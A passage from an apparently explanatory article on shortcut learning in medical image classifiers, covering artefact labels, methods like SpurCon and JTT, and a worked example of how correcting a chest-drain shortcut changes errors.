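A hospital that can label artefacts in only a few hundred images should therefore start with validation and test images. If it also wants to change the training, it should next try weighting by estimated labels, which requires few resources and achieved most of SpurCon's improvement on CheXpert. Methods that used no artefact labels at any stage have achieved little on medical images. The neural classification tree tied with standard training on ISIC, and JTT without group labels did not beat standard training in the pacemaker experiment. The benefit of labels is less certain than the size of the gains suggests, because the baseline on CheXpert was weak and the test sets were small. Labels also help only with artefacts that somebody has noticed.

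Kina and Petersen conclude from two older comparisons that existing methods succeed only partly, often reduce overall performance, and give results that vary with the dataset and the shortcut. The comparisons are MEDFAIR, a 2023 benchmark of fairness methods for medical imaging, and a later study of how such models perform at new sites.

The effect of a correction on average accuracy depends on how often the artefact matches the correct diagnosis. On the CheXpert test set of Nadir and colleagues, where aligned and conflicting cases are about equally common, average accuracy rose along with worst-group accuracy. In an ordinary archive, it would usually fall. In the running example, the best predictor that uses both the drain and the lung makes 298 mistakes in 10,000 patients, while one that uses only the lung makes 1,000. Both miss the same 80 pneumothoraces in patients who already have a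 drain. The predictor that uses both also misses all 200 untreated pneumothoraces. The lung-only predictor finds 180 of these but raises 882 more false alarms, or about five for each additional patient found.
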